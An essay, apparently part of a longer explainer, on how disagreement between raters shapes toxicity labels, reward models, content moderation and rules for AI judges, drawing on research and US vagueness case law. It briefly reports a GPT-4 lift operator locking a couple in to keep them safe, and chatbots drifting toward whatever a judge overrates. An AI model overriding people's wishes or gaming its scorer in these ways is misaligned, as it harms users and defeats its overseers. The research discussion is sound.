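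In a further experiment, new raters judged 1,351 tweets, and some were also told which dialect each tweet was probably in. Raters answered whether a tweet could offend anyone, with "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. For dialect tweets, the average was 0.55 among raters who weren't told the dialect and 0.44 among those who were. Adding more raters without this information would only have produced a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The raters were mostly white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

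Other differences follow people's beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. Those with more traditional values found swearing more offensive, with a weaker correlation of 0.25. Attitudes were even more weakly correlated with ratings of posts in African American English.

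The same study compared Perspective's scores with different raters' answers on a larger set of posts. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings from people who scored high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with ratings from those who scored low. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is only weak evidence that the model had absorbed one group's view. There is firmer evidence that the choice of raters matters. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for otherwise similar people. A company's choice of raters therefore affects which standard its model learns, even if the company doesn't consider who they are.

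### Can current models predict disagreement?

A developer could ask a language model to estimate how raters would split over a label instead of paying hundreds of them. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition that tested this on four datasets. Entrants had to predict either the proportion of raters who chose each label or the label a particular rater chose.

In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) put examples of raters' earlier labels in a language model's prompt and found that it could predict individual raters' answers effectively. Adding up those predictions also gave competitive estimates of the proportion of raters who chose each label, so a developer may not have to choose between predicting individuals and predicting proportions. They also found it promising to train a smaller model directly on these proportions. But in such a competition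 the model can learn from the raters' earlier labels, and a site usually knows far less about its future readers.

Reasoning can make models worse at predicting how much people will disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tested models of five sizes on three tasks with 12 kinds of prompt. Some had learned to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for reaching answers that software can check. This reasoning significantly harmed predictions where people disagreed most. A likely reason is that the training rewards finding the one correct answer, while the task is to estimate how many people would give each of two answers. The models are now well over a year old, but developers still train models this way, so it would be unwise to assume that a model that reasons better will also predict public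 disagreement better.

These studies measure how well models reproduce raters' answers. They don't test whether a chatbot trained on the proportion of raters who chose each label, or on individual raters' labels, treats people better than one trained on majority labels.

### When comparisons become an election

Developers often train chatbots on comparisons instead of labels. Raters choose the better of two replies, a model learns to give replies scores that predict these choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to earn high scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters' standards differ, this procedure ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count.

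The Borda count of a reply is the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative. The standard scoring model assumes that raters choose reply a over reply b with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b))),

where u is a reply's score. Fitting the model adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted average win rate matches its actual one, apart from a small correction that keeps scores from growing too large. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the reply with the highest Borda count gets the highest score. The proof assumes unlimited data, every pair of replies being equally likely to come up, and a model flexible enough to fit any set of scores.

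Suppose a chatbot has drafted three replies to a weak argument. One is blunt ("You're missing the point"), one is gentle ("I read it differently") and one is evasive ("Interesting thought!"). Sixty per cent of raters value frankness and rank the blunt reply first, the gentle one second and the evasive one last. The other 40% value courtesy and rank the gentle reply first, the evasive one second and the blunt one last.

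| Reply | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 60% against gentle, 60% against evasive | 0.60 |
| Gentle | 40% against blunt, 100% against evasive | 0.70 |
| Evasive | 40% against blunt, 0% against gentle | 0.20 |

Training favours the gentle reply, although most raters prefer the blunt one to either alternative. If the developer had left out the evasive draft, which no rater ranks first, the blunt reply would have won by 60% to 40%.

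Raters can change the result by misreporting their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that they may have an incentive to do so. If everyone who values frankness pretends to like the gentle reply least, its Borda count drops to 0.40, the evasive reply's rises to 0.50, and the blunt reply wins with 0.60.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one reply to another. In an example from the same paper, most customers of a college admissions chatbot come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% of students who need it and takes 1 point from each of the others. Including it gains 1.2 points per student on average, but 80% of students would vote against it. The researchers proved that no method can always recover average benefit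 from comparisons alone, however many there are. Random error is less of a problem. If it affects every reply in the same way, ranking replies by Borda count will normally give the same order as ranking them by average benefit.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single score. They tested it on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one, with no record of which task each rater had. The range was wider where the two aims conflicted. The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers and counted how often a scoring model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one.

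| Scoring model trained on both kinds of data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Representing the disagreement didn't help by itself, and the harmful answer won slightly more often when the researchers compared average scores. The improvement came from judging replies cautiously, so that each had to do well even on the least favourable view of it. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with these scores, so the table shows which replies would have earned a reward, which may differ from what a chatbot would have learned.

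### Why optimising is harsher than classifying

A classifier sorts comments that people wrote for their own reasons. But when a developer trains a chatbot on a judge's scores, the chatbot's replies shift towards whatever the judge overrates.

Suppose a judge is right about 99% of a chatbot's drafts, but gives its highest marks to the other 1%, which contain sarcastic insults that it mistakes for praise. This is an excellent classifier. If the developer generates 100 drafts for each question and keeps the one with the highest score, the set will include at least one sarcastic insult

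1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

of the time, and the insult will win. Repeated training has a similar effect, since each round makes the winning style more common in the next.

Inconsistent scores cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose a score is a draft's real quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. On average, half of the winning draft's lead over a typical draft will be luck. Scoring each draft several times reduces the share due to luck.

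Under majority labels, a reply that 49% of readers would find uncivil counts as civil, just like one that 5% would. If users reward frankness, a chatbot trained on these labels can become ruder without penalty until nearly half its readers object. Training on the proportion of readers who object would penalize the chatbot for each additional reader it offends, which is a good reason to keep the proportions even if the final product never displays them.

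Developers have used Perspective's disputed toxicity scores both to remove text from training data and to grade the models trained on what was left. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this hid the tool's errors. If the filter removed harmless posts in African American English, the resulting model would understand the dialect less well, and a test that penalised the same dialect would not reveal the loss. The standard also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained the service without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public benchmark. A developer who had worked to climb that ranking might have improved the model or only fitted it to the quirks of one version of Perspective.

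### Conditions for training on a disputed concept

No single level of agreement can settle whether a concept is fit for training. If the clear remarks in the earlier test divide evenly between civil and uncivil, alpha is about 0.58, below the usual minimum of 0.667. It matters more whether labellers still split on the disputed 30% after relabelling it carefully with context such as dialect, and whether that split follows lasting differences between people. Unless both are true, the developer can train on the new majority labels.

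If it does, the developer has to say whose standard the model should learn. "Adult members of this forum" is a population someone can sample, and p has a definite value for it. "People" is too vague, and in practice it will mean whoever accepted the labelling job. The majority of a named population may still be wrong, but naming the population gives everyone else a specific choice to object to.

How hard the developer optimises also matters. Labels with an alpha of 0.58 may be good enough to sort an archive or to choose which replies a person should review. They are much riskier as the only reward in a long training run, where a small group of misjudged replies can come to dominate. A developer who uses them this way should pause training at intervals and have new raters from the named population check the highest-scoring replies, because mistakes will collect there.

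The last condition is that the score can record doubt or the chatbot can express it. A chatbot can often replace a disputed reply with another. If readers disagree about whether "You're missing the point" is uncivil, it can say "I read it differently" and explain why, which both groups may accept. A scoring model that keeps a range of scores for each reply can reward such alternatives by judging each reply by the low end of its range. Too much of this caution produces the evasive reply, which was nobody's first choice in the example. Sometimes no reply will satisfy both groups. If a user asks for a savage satire of a politician, the chatbot must either write something that many readers would call uncivil or refuse a request that many consider legitimate. A developer who trains on a single score has already made that choice, perhaps without knowing it.

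## When is a concept too disputed to enforce against people?

A chatbot can replace a reply that divides readers with a milder one. But when a site moderates people's comments, it must decide whether to remove something a person has already written, and the decision may depend on which moderator reads it.

Suppose a share p of a site's moderators would call a particular comment uncivil, even after reading it carefully. Two moderators chosen at random and judging separately would disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), by the earlier formula. The site could instead have a panel decide by majority vote. The table shows how often two individuals, or two panels, would disagree.

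| Share who would call it uncivil | Two individuals | Two panels of three | Two panels of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 42% | 34% | 18% |
| 90% | 18% | 5% | 0.2% |

If each moderator independently votes "uncivil" with probability p, a majority of three does so with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 78% when p is 70% and 97% when p is 90%. A panel is more likely than a single moderator to vote the way most moderators would, so two panels are more likely to agree than two individuals. When moderators are evenly split, a panel of any odd size is equally likely to reach either verdict.

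The site could protect more authors by removing a comment only if all three panel members vote to remove it. The chance of removal is then p³, where p is the share of moderators who would remove the comment, so one that divides moderators evenly comes down 12.5% of the time instead of 50%. Chance still matters, but now most for comments that about 79% of moderators would remove, which have an even chance of staying up. Their authors have a weaker complaint, since most moderators think the comments uncivil. However, the site will also leave up 27% of the comments that nine in ten moderators would remove.

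Small risks also add up. Suppose the site suspends anyone who has three comments removed, and someone posts ten comments that 20% of moderators would each call uncivil. If a different moderator reads each comment, that person has about a 32% chance of being suspended, even though most moderators would have allowed each one.

### Two forums with the same alpha

A single alpha for a whole dataset can't show how many authors face this lottery. On one hypothetical forum, half the comments have a p of 0.9 and half have a p of 0.1. On another, moderators all agree on 64% of the comments, judging half of those uncivil, and split evenly on the other 36%. By the formula given earlier, alpha is 0.64 on both forums, and two random moderators would disagree on 18% of the comments on each.

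Panels of three would cut disagreement on the first forum to about 5%, but they wouldn't change it on the second, where all the disagreement is about comments on which opinion is evenly split. If the second forum's owners could identify the 64% of comments that are clear, they could enforce the rule only on those without treating anyone arbitrarily.

Whether a rule is fit to enforce therefore depends on p for the comment in question, the severity of the penalty, and how common violations are. The penalty matters because a 42% chance of an opposite verdict is less serious when the site hides a comment behind a click than when it closes an account.

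### How a good judge can be wrong about most of its flags

A hypothetical site has a million comments, 5% of which are uncivil by the reference standard. Its AI judge correctly classifies about 90% of the uncivil comments and 90% of the civil ones, which is better than most of the untrained people in the coding studies did.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncivil | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
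| Civil | 95,000 | 855,000 | 950,000 |
| Total | 140,000 | 860,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 140,000 flags, 95,000 (68%) are wrong. The judge is 90% accurate overall, but a site that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate. For nine in ten flags to be right, the judge would have to find the same 45,000 uncivil comments while wrongly flagging only one civil comment in 190.

These figures assume the reference label is correct. If the label comes from a majority vote, some of the 95,000 will be comments that 40% of readers would also have flagged. The people who wrote them can still complain, but about a disputed standard rather than a plain mistake.

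Violations can be much rarer on real platforms. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets sampled from a single day in September 2022. On average across languages, 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's policy at the time. At that rate, 97% of the flags from the judge in the example would be wrong.

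The researchers then tested actual classifiers and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. No cut-off gave any classifier both high precision and high recall, and GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets but also flagged a great many that weren't hateful. A large share of the mistakes were tweets that used crude or aggressive language without attacking a protected group. Such tweets made up 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets. The classifiers also flagged people who quoted hateful language without endorsing it.

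The scores were more useful for deciding what people should read first. About half the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2%. In a million tweets, reviewers who read the top 32,000 would find roughly 1,450 hateful ones, or about one in 22. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using AI this way and leaving the decision to several people who review each tweet independently. They expect the fewest errors on extreme hate speech, where their annotators agreed most, compared with only moderate agreement near the boundary.

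Human review catches fewer of the machine's errors when the moderator tends to make the same mistakes. Suppose a moderator who is also right 90% of the time reviews all 140,000 flags in the example. If the moderator's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, the moderator will uphold 40,500 correct flags and 9,500 wrong ones, so 19% of removals will be wrong. But people and machines may find the same comments difficult. If the moderator recognises only 60% of the machine's wrong flags, 38,000 will get through, and 48% of removals will be wrong.

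### Estimating p for one comment

A site that wants to act only on comments that nearly everyone condemns has to find out which ones those are. The usual 95% margin of error for a share estimated from n raters is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

When p is near 0.9, this is about 0.19 with ten raters and 0.06 with a hundred. The formula is rough for small groups. If nine out of ten raters call a comment uncivil, a better approximation puts p between about 0.60 and 0.98, so as many as four readers in ten might disagree. Three unanimous raters are even weaker evidence. If only 37% of the population would call a comment uncivil, three random raters will still all call it uncivil about one time in 20.

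A site can't ask a hundred people about each of a million comments, but it could ask them about 500 typical ones, which would take about 140 hours of work at ten seconds per answer. Moderators could then compare new comments with those. The site could also send a random sample of its removals to second moderators who don't know the original verdicts. This would show how often a different moderator would have left a removed comment up, though it wouldn't reveal p for any single comment.

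The margin of error also assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people whose standard the rule adopts, so the site must first specify who those people are, as a developer must before training a model.

### "Annoying" to whom?

American courts face a similar problem when defendants argue that a criminal law is too vague. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, a court won't enforce the law if it doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes, or if it has so few standards that it invites arbitrary enforcement.

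In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a pavement and behave in a manner "annoying to persons passing by". The Ohio Supreme Court had upheld the convictions of a student demonstrator and several pickets. It reasoned that everyone understands the word "annoying" and that a violation didn't depend on how sensitive each complainant was. But it didn't say whose sensitivity counted, which could have been the arresting officer's, the jury's or a hypothetical reasonable person's.

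The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ordinance because it was vague and because it violated the right of assembly. Justice Stewart, writing for the majority, distinguished an "imprecise but comprehensible normative standard" from a law that specifies no standard at all, and concluded that Cincinnati's ordinance specified none. In the terms used here, the city had made guilt depend on p without naming the population. A forum that bans whatever "other users find disrespectful" makes the same mistake.

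The Court accepted imprecise wording a year later in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). About 200 people had demonstrated beside a high school over the treatment of its Black students, and a court fined Richard Grayned $25 under an ordinance against noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school session. Justice Marshall gave three objections to vague laws. People can be punished without fair warning, police and juries are left to make policy case by case, and people who can't tell what is forbidden avoid lawful speech.

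Marshall thought the case was close but upheld the ordinance. It applied only to noise that was made wilfully, was incompatible with normal school activity, and caused the disruption. The justices found the phrase "tends to disturb" troubling, but they took it to cover only actual or imminent disruption because Illinois courts had already read a similar phrase narrowly. An observer can check whether lessons stopped without deciding whether the protesters were annoying.

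A forum could try something similar by banning remarks that derail a discussion. Moderators would then have to show that a thread had turned from its subject to a quarrel about the remark. This would be harder to judge than whether a class was disrupted, because the people who replied angrily also helped to derail the thread.

### What the judges disagree about

The US Supreme Court treated disagreement between judges as evidence that a law was too vague in the case of Samuel Johnson, who had pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a convicted felon. Federal law raised the minimum sentence to 15 years for anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, which included any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The government argued that one of Johnson's earlier convictions, for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, counted as a violent felony.

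In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the residual clause of the Armed Career Criminal Act was too vague. Judges had to imagine how a crime is ordinarily committed, estimate the risk in that imaginary case, and decide whether the risk was serious enough to make the crime a violent felony. The Court had already interpreted the clause four times without finding a test that worked for other crimes, and it treated those failures as evidence that no clear standard existed.

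Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, also considered disagreement among the lower courts. He gave little weight to their splits over particular crimes, because even clear laws produce close cases. The "most telling feature" of their decisions, he wrote, was that judges disagreed about what they were supposed to be asking. In conspiracy cases, for example, some considered only the danger of agreeing to commit a crime, while others also considered how likely the conspirators were to carry it out.

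Two moderators enforcing a rule against incivility may both ask whether a remark is needlessly disrespectful, yet disagree about "You're really missing the point here, Neil" because one is slightly stricter. Panels or a higher threshold for removal can limit the damage from this kind of dispute about degree. But if one moderator is judging manners and the other is judging harm to democracy, a larger panel would only show how many people prefer each question, so the site's owners have to choose the question before they enforce anything.

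AI judges may show a similar pattern. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had models apply the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network, and cite the rules that supported their decisions. The correlation between how often Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 cited each rule was 0.87 when they reached the same decision and 0.48 when they disagreed. Some of that drop is expected, because a model that removes a post needs a rule against it, while a model that allows the post may cite an exception. But a site could use the citations to check whether its judges are applying different rules or applying the same rule with different strictness.

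Justice Thomas didn't think the disagreement proved much. He agreed that Johnson's sentence couldn't stand but argued that ordinary interpretation was enough to decide the case, since merely possessing a shotgun is too remote from injuring anyone. A history of confused decisions might show that judges have reasoned badly rather than that the law has no workable meaning. A site should likewise try a clearer codebook and better training before concluding that a rule is unworkable.

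Defenders of a vague rule can also point to its clear cases. Justice White, dissenting in *Coates*, said that anyone should know that assault or blocking the pavement annoys people. Similarly, Massaro and Stryker found evidence that citizens agree fairly substantially with each other and with researchers about what counts as political incivility, and they reject the idea that such judgments are purely personal or partisan.

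The majority in *Johnson* replied that clear cases don't save a vague law. Spitting in someone's face is surely annoying, but Cincinnati's ordinance against annoying conduct was still void. The reply is persuasive because the people who need protection are those in the unclear cases, and a law that covers both kinds of case leaves them exposed. A forum would do better to write a rule that covers only the clear cases. If nearly everyone agrees that slurs aimed at another participant are uncivil, the forum can ban those slurs without banning incivility in general.

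The Court also said that it didn't generally doubt laws that ask whether someone's actual conduct created a "substantial risk". That helps the case for incivility rules, because moderators judge an actual comment rather than an imagined ordinary one. A rule gives less warning the more often people reach opposite verdicts under it, but none of these decisions sets a maximum rate of disagreement.

### A remark that almost everyone would call uncivil

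High agreement may still not be enough when the enforcer is a government. In December 2018, Louise Barron correctly told the elected board of Southborough, Massachusetts, that it had broken the state's open meeting law. The board's policy required remarks to be "respectful and courteous" and prohibited rude or personal ones. The chair, Daniel Kolenda, accused Barron of slander and moved to stop the public comment session. Barron called Kolenda "a Hitler". According to Barron's complaint, Kolenda then shouted at her and threatened to have her escorted out.

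In *Barron v. Kolenda* (2023), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts ruled for Barron, holding that the policy violated two articles of the state's Declaration of Rights. Article 19 protects the right to assemble in an "orderly and peaceable manner" and ask officials to redress wrongs, and the court said that being orderly and peaceable doesn't require being courteous. It also noted that the colonists were often rude about the king, which recalls the argument that civility rules protect powerful people from protest.

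Article 16 protects free speech. Because the policy restricted political speech based on its content, the town had to show that the policy served a compelling interest and was narrowly drawn. The court found that the policy met neither requirement. It also found that the policy appeared to discriminate by viewpoint, since residents could praise officials lavishly but not criticise them harshly. Barron had withdrawn her federal claims, so the decision doesn't rest on the First Amendment.

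Vagueness played only a small part in the ruling. The court mentioned it near the end, when explaining that the policy was too broad, too vague and too easy to manipulate for any of it to survive. Its main reasoning would apply even if every resident agreed about which remarks were rude. Most would probably have agreed about this one, since comparing an opponent to Hitler was among the few things that all the cable hosts in Jamieson and colleagues' study condemned.

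The town may still limit how long people speak and remove those who disrupt other speakers. These rules restrict when and how people speak, but not what they say. They are also easier to apply consistently, because anyone can check a clock to see whether a speaker has gone over three minutes.

### How far the comparison with courts goes

These constitutional limits bind governments. The due process guarantee in *Johnson* applies when a government takes someone's life, liberty or property, and a private forum takes none of these when it deletes a comment. Johnson faced at least 15 years in prison, while someone whose comment is deleted can usually post it elsewhere. The reasoning in *Barron* applies least to private forums. A discussion group may want courtesy for its own sake, and members who dislike the rule can leave, whereas residents who want to criticise their town's government can't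 easily move away.

Private sites also have remedies that courts lack. In *Grayned*, the Supreme Court said it had no power to narrow a state law itself. A forum's owners can quickly rewrite a vague rule and restore the comments they removed under it. They can also make a borderline comment less visible instead of deleting it.

AI developers are even less like courts, since training a chatbot punishes nobody. A user whose request the chatbot refuses loses some help but not a right. A developer acts more like a court if it closes people's accounts because an AI judge found their requests "harmful". Those users lose something they had, and they can reasonably ask which rule they broke and how they could have known.

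The reasons behind the doctrine apply even where the doctrine does not, and arbitrary enforcement is a problem on private platforms. Tonneau and colleagues checked their sample of tweets after five months and found that only about 20% of the hateful ones were gone. Violent hate speech was no more likely to disappear than other hate speech, so anyone whose tweet Twitter removed could have pointed to worse ones that remained.

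Governments also influence private enforcement. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover for systematically failing to remove illegal content, and Germany had a law with a similar aim when Tonneau and colleagues collected the tweets they studied. The risk of such a fine gives a platform a motive to remove borderline speech without an official order. This weakens the argument that constitutional concerns are irrelevant when a private company makes the decision.

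### Would one consistent machine be fairer?

A site could try to end the lottery by having one model judge every comment. If the model always gives the same text the same verdict, the chance of opposite verdicts falls from 2p(1 − p) to zero, even when readers are evenly split. This would be fairer, because people who posted the same words would be treated the same, and users could learn from past decisions what the site removes.

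But a consistent answer can still be wrong. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates random changes between runs from systematic bias, and keeping the model and its settings the same can remove only the random changes.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives an example from a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was extremely repeatable, with an alpha of 0.99 between runs on one set of questions, yet it changed 19% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less repeatable, with an alpha of 0.96, but changed only 4%. A moderation model usually sees one comment at a time, so this bias may not affect it, but others could, such as sensitivity to dialect or spelling.

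The more repeatable model is also not necessarily closer to human judgment. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two older models score the same responses three times. Llama 3 8B was exactly consistent 97% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 92% of the time, but Llama's scores matched human ratings less well.

In the Bluesky study, 95–96% of each model's decisions stayed the same when the researchers changed how detailed its instructions were. This consistency might reassure a site's owners, but it might also mean that the models were relying on a general idea of what deserves removal. If so, the owners would have trouble correcting them by adding detail to the policy.

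AI judges disagree with one another too, so the decision on a post depends partly on an arbitrary choice of model. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) examined the same problem in an earlier generation of classifiers, where models that perform equally well overall can make different decisions about individual posts. A site makes this choice once, when it buys the model, and the result applies to every user.

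This can be worse than the old lottery for people who lose. Suppose 30% of available models would remove a certain phrase. If ten sites each picked a model independently, the chance that all ten would remove it is about six in a million. If all ten use the same model, the chance is 30%. Someone who naturally writes that way could find no site that would publish their writing, even though most models would have allowed the phrase.

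### Who settles the dispute?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues raise an objection that would apply even to a model with no such faults. They describe "ambiguity collapse", in which a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model picks one, bypassing the ways people would normally argue over its meaning. When moderators are evenly split over whether a remark is uncivil, a machine that consistently labels it uncivil applies one side's interpretation rather than discovering that the remark is uncivil, and nobody has to deliberate or defend the choice.

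In one of their examples, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its catalogue so that it could comply with a state law against library books that depict "sex acts". The Bible contains passages that might qualify, but a yes or no from ChatGPT gives school officials no reason to discuss what the law should mean for books like it.

Institutions settle disputed meanings all the time, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept. Illinois courts decided what "tending to disturb" meant, and their decision bound the people of Rockford. If a rule couldn't be interpreted until everyone agreed on its meaning, it would never be enforced. Human moderators don't always deliberate either. Many decide quickly and alone, and a user who gets a form letter from a person has no better explanation than one who gets it from a machine.

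This answer works if someone takes responsibility for the interpretation. The site's owners could study how the model treats disputed remarks, decide whether they agree, and publish the resulting rule with examples and the name of a person who can change it. The model would then be applying the owners' decision. Appeals would have to go to people who can overrule the model, since rerunning it on the same comment would produce the same verdict.

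Courts still have the advantage of being able to leave a disputed question open, which is hard to copy. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that judges often decide cases narrowly, and sometimes decline to decide them, so that people can go on arguing about the larger question. A model that judges every comment in effect settles thousands of borderline questions at once, including many the site's owners have never considered.

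The history of *Johnson* suggests that machine enforcement can also hide how vague a rule is. The Supreme Court had twice rejected the claim that the provision was too vague. It changed its mind after nine years, largely because judges kept disagreeing in published opinions. If a single machine had decided all those cases, there would have been no conflicting decisions to point to. The provision would have been just as vague, and people would still have gone to prison under it. A site that replaces its moderators with one model loses the same evidence of vagueness, unless it keeps asking people to judge a sample of comments without seeing the model's verdicts.

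## How should disagreement shape the instructions given to an AI judge?

Suppose the owners of a discussion site want an AI judge to do most of the moderating, and their only rule is "Remove uncivil comments". Members, moderators and models can all apply "uncivil" differently. So the owners need to find out which parts of the concept their members agree about, and base the rule on those.

### Testing the concept one act at a time

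The owners first list acts that a reader can point to in a comment, such as name-calling. They then choose whose standard the rule will follow, in this case adults who have posted on the site in the past year. For each act, they collect 20 real comments and ask 100 randomly chosen members about each one. Members can answer "uncivil", "civil" or "either answer is reasonable". Only "uncivil" answers count towards p, so members who would accept a comment as civil don't count towards removing it. Five acts require 10,000 answers, or about 28 hours of work at ten seconds each.

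The shares in this table are invented.

| Act and sample comment | Average p | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: "Say that again, Neil, and you'll get punched" | 0.96 | Keep |
| Name-calling aimed at a participant: "You're an idiot, Neil" | 0.92 | Keep |
| Demand for silence: "Shut up, Neil" | 0.74 | Keep, but a person decides |
| Accusation of lying: "That's a lie, Neil" | 0.55 | Narrow |
| Vulgarity aimed at nobody: "Fix the damn road" | 0.30 | Drop |

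Dropping the vulgarity clause loses little, because a swear word used as a name for Neil is still name-calling. The average of 0.55 for accusations of lying could mean that members split over every comment, or that there are two kinds of comment, which members judged differently. Suppose ten of the 20 comments simply called someone a liar and had an average p of 0.85, while the other ten disputed a particular statement, gave a reason, and had an average of 0.25. The owners could then narrow the clause to cover only bare accusations. If all 20 comments had been near 0.55, narrowing it would not have helped. Because the owners noticed this pattern only after seeing the answers, it may be partly due to chance, and they will have to check it on new comments.

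The survey asks members for their opinions, but the finished rule will ask judges for a ruling.

### The rewritten rule

The original text was three words long:

> Remove uncivil comments.

The new text is longer, but it covers less:

The instructions to an AI judge could prohibit four kinds of remark aimed at another person in the same discussion. The first is calling the person an insulting name. "You're an idiot, Neil" breaks this clause, but "That's an idiotic plan, Neil" does not, because it criticises the plan. The second is threatening the person with harm, which covers "Say that again and you'll get punched" but not "Say that again and you'll lose the vote", because the latter predicts a political defeat. The third is telling the person to stop taking part, as in "Shut up, Neil". "Let's get back to the road, Neil" is allowed because Neil can still speak. The fourth is calling the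 person a liar without saying which statement is false and why. "You're a liar, Neil" breaks this clause, but "That's a lie, Neil. The minutes show the opposite" does not, because Neil can answer it. Whatever the clauses say, people may criticise ideas, decisions and work as harshly as they like, and may quote an insult or threat to report it or object to it. The judge should follow the wording and not extend a clause to a remark because it seems just as rude. It should judge each clause separately, together with these exceptions, and answer "breaks it", "does not break it" or "either answer is reasonable".

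"You're really missing the point here, Neil" breaks none of these clauses, and its author could have known that before posting it.

### Why the clauses use cases

Each clause has a one-sentence definition and two decided cases with reasons. Budak and colleagues' experiment on people supports this choice, since a few practice posts with explained answers were more cost-effective than a codebook.

Models may not benefit in the same way. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compared written policy with past decisions on 1,000 random posts from Bluesky. Gemini 3.5 did about equally well with either, with an F1 of 0.60 using the full policy and 0.59 using ten typical examples of each kind of violation. Most of the open models did worse with examples. Examples also made Gemma 4 more than six times slower, partly because many of the posts contained images. The full policy, which people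 may skim, slowed Gemma 4 much less, from 61 posts a minute with only the labels and their definitions to 49.

The models also flagged too many posts, especially as "rude", when their examples were the removed posts that most resembled the post under review. An imbalance in the examples may explain this. The models saw ten removed posts for each of nine labels but only ten safe posts in total, and the safe posts came from verified organisations such as news outlets. A borderline joke would therefore appear beside similar jokes that moderators had removed, but none that they had left up.

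That is why the rewritten rule pairs every case with a very similar one that gets the opposite verdict. OpenAI does something like this for its own models. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company uses few examples, often chooses ones near a boundary, and usually shows both an acceptable and an unacceptable answer.

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested the effect of giving past decisions to two models, Jev and Laya, which read a policy but return only a choice or a score. The tests included Reddit communities' own rules and Facebook's policy on hate speech. Past decisions generally helped Jev pick the right rule. They often changed how many comments Laya flagged without making it better at telling violations from harmless comments. The owners should check for this by running their judge with and without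 past decisions, because they don't need past decisions just to make a judge stricter.

In both studies, the models received past decisions without the reasons for them. The idea that reasons help a model is therefore still an assumption borrowed from research on people.

### Exceptions, method and verdicts

There is better evidence for written exceptions. In the Bluesky study, adding detailed rules about what each label covers and excludes roughly halved the share of random posts that models flagged, and raised F1 by up to 25%. But exceptions can also cause disagreement. When Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen 3.5 called it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. Two of the researchers reviewed these disputes and agreed on the better decision in only 40% of them. The rewritten rule therefore makes the exceptions override the clauses, though judges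 can still disagree about whether a remark attacks Neil or his plan.

The judge is instructed to keep to the rule's wording because models tend to read rules broadly. In an extreme example, He, Nadeem and colleagues told GPT-4 to run a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. The model was told that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, it locked them in the lift to keep them safe. GPT-4 is an old model, but a moderation model could similarly stretch a ban on insults to cover blunt disagreement. Naming a method of interpretation doesn't reliably make judges agree, so the rule's owners need to test whether this instruction works for their rule.

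Judging each clause separately is a compromise. Liao and colleagues found that models are more lenient when they see a whole ruleset at once, and nobody has shown which reading is better. Separate verdicts at least let the site tell an author which clause the comment broke. In that experiment, the researchers sent each rule with any general rules about priority and any other rules it mentioned. The owners should likewise send the exceptions with every clause. False alarms add up when each clause gets its own verdict, but having only four clauses limits them.

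The third verdict, "either answer is reasonable", keeps the judge from having to guess, the problem Guerdan and colleagues identified with forced choices. A model might use this verdict constantly or never, so the owners can compare how often the model and the members chose it for the same comments.

### What happens after the verdict

The owners now match the penalty to the level of agreement.

| Average p in the survey | If the judge finds a breach | Appeal |
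|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more (clauses A and B) | The software hides the comment and tells the author which clause it broke | One person who has not seen the judge's reasons |
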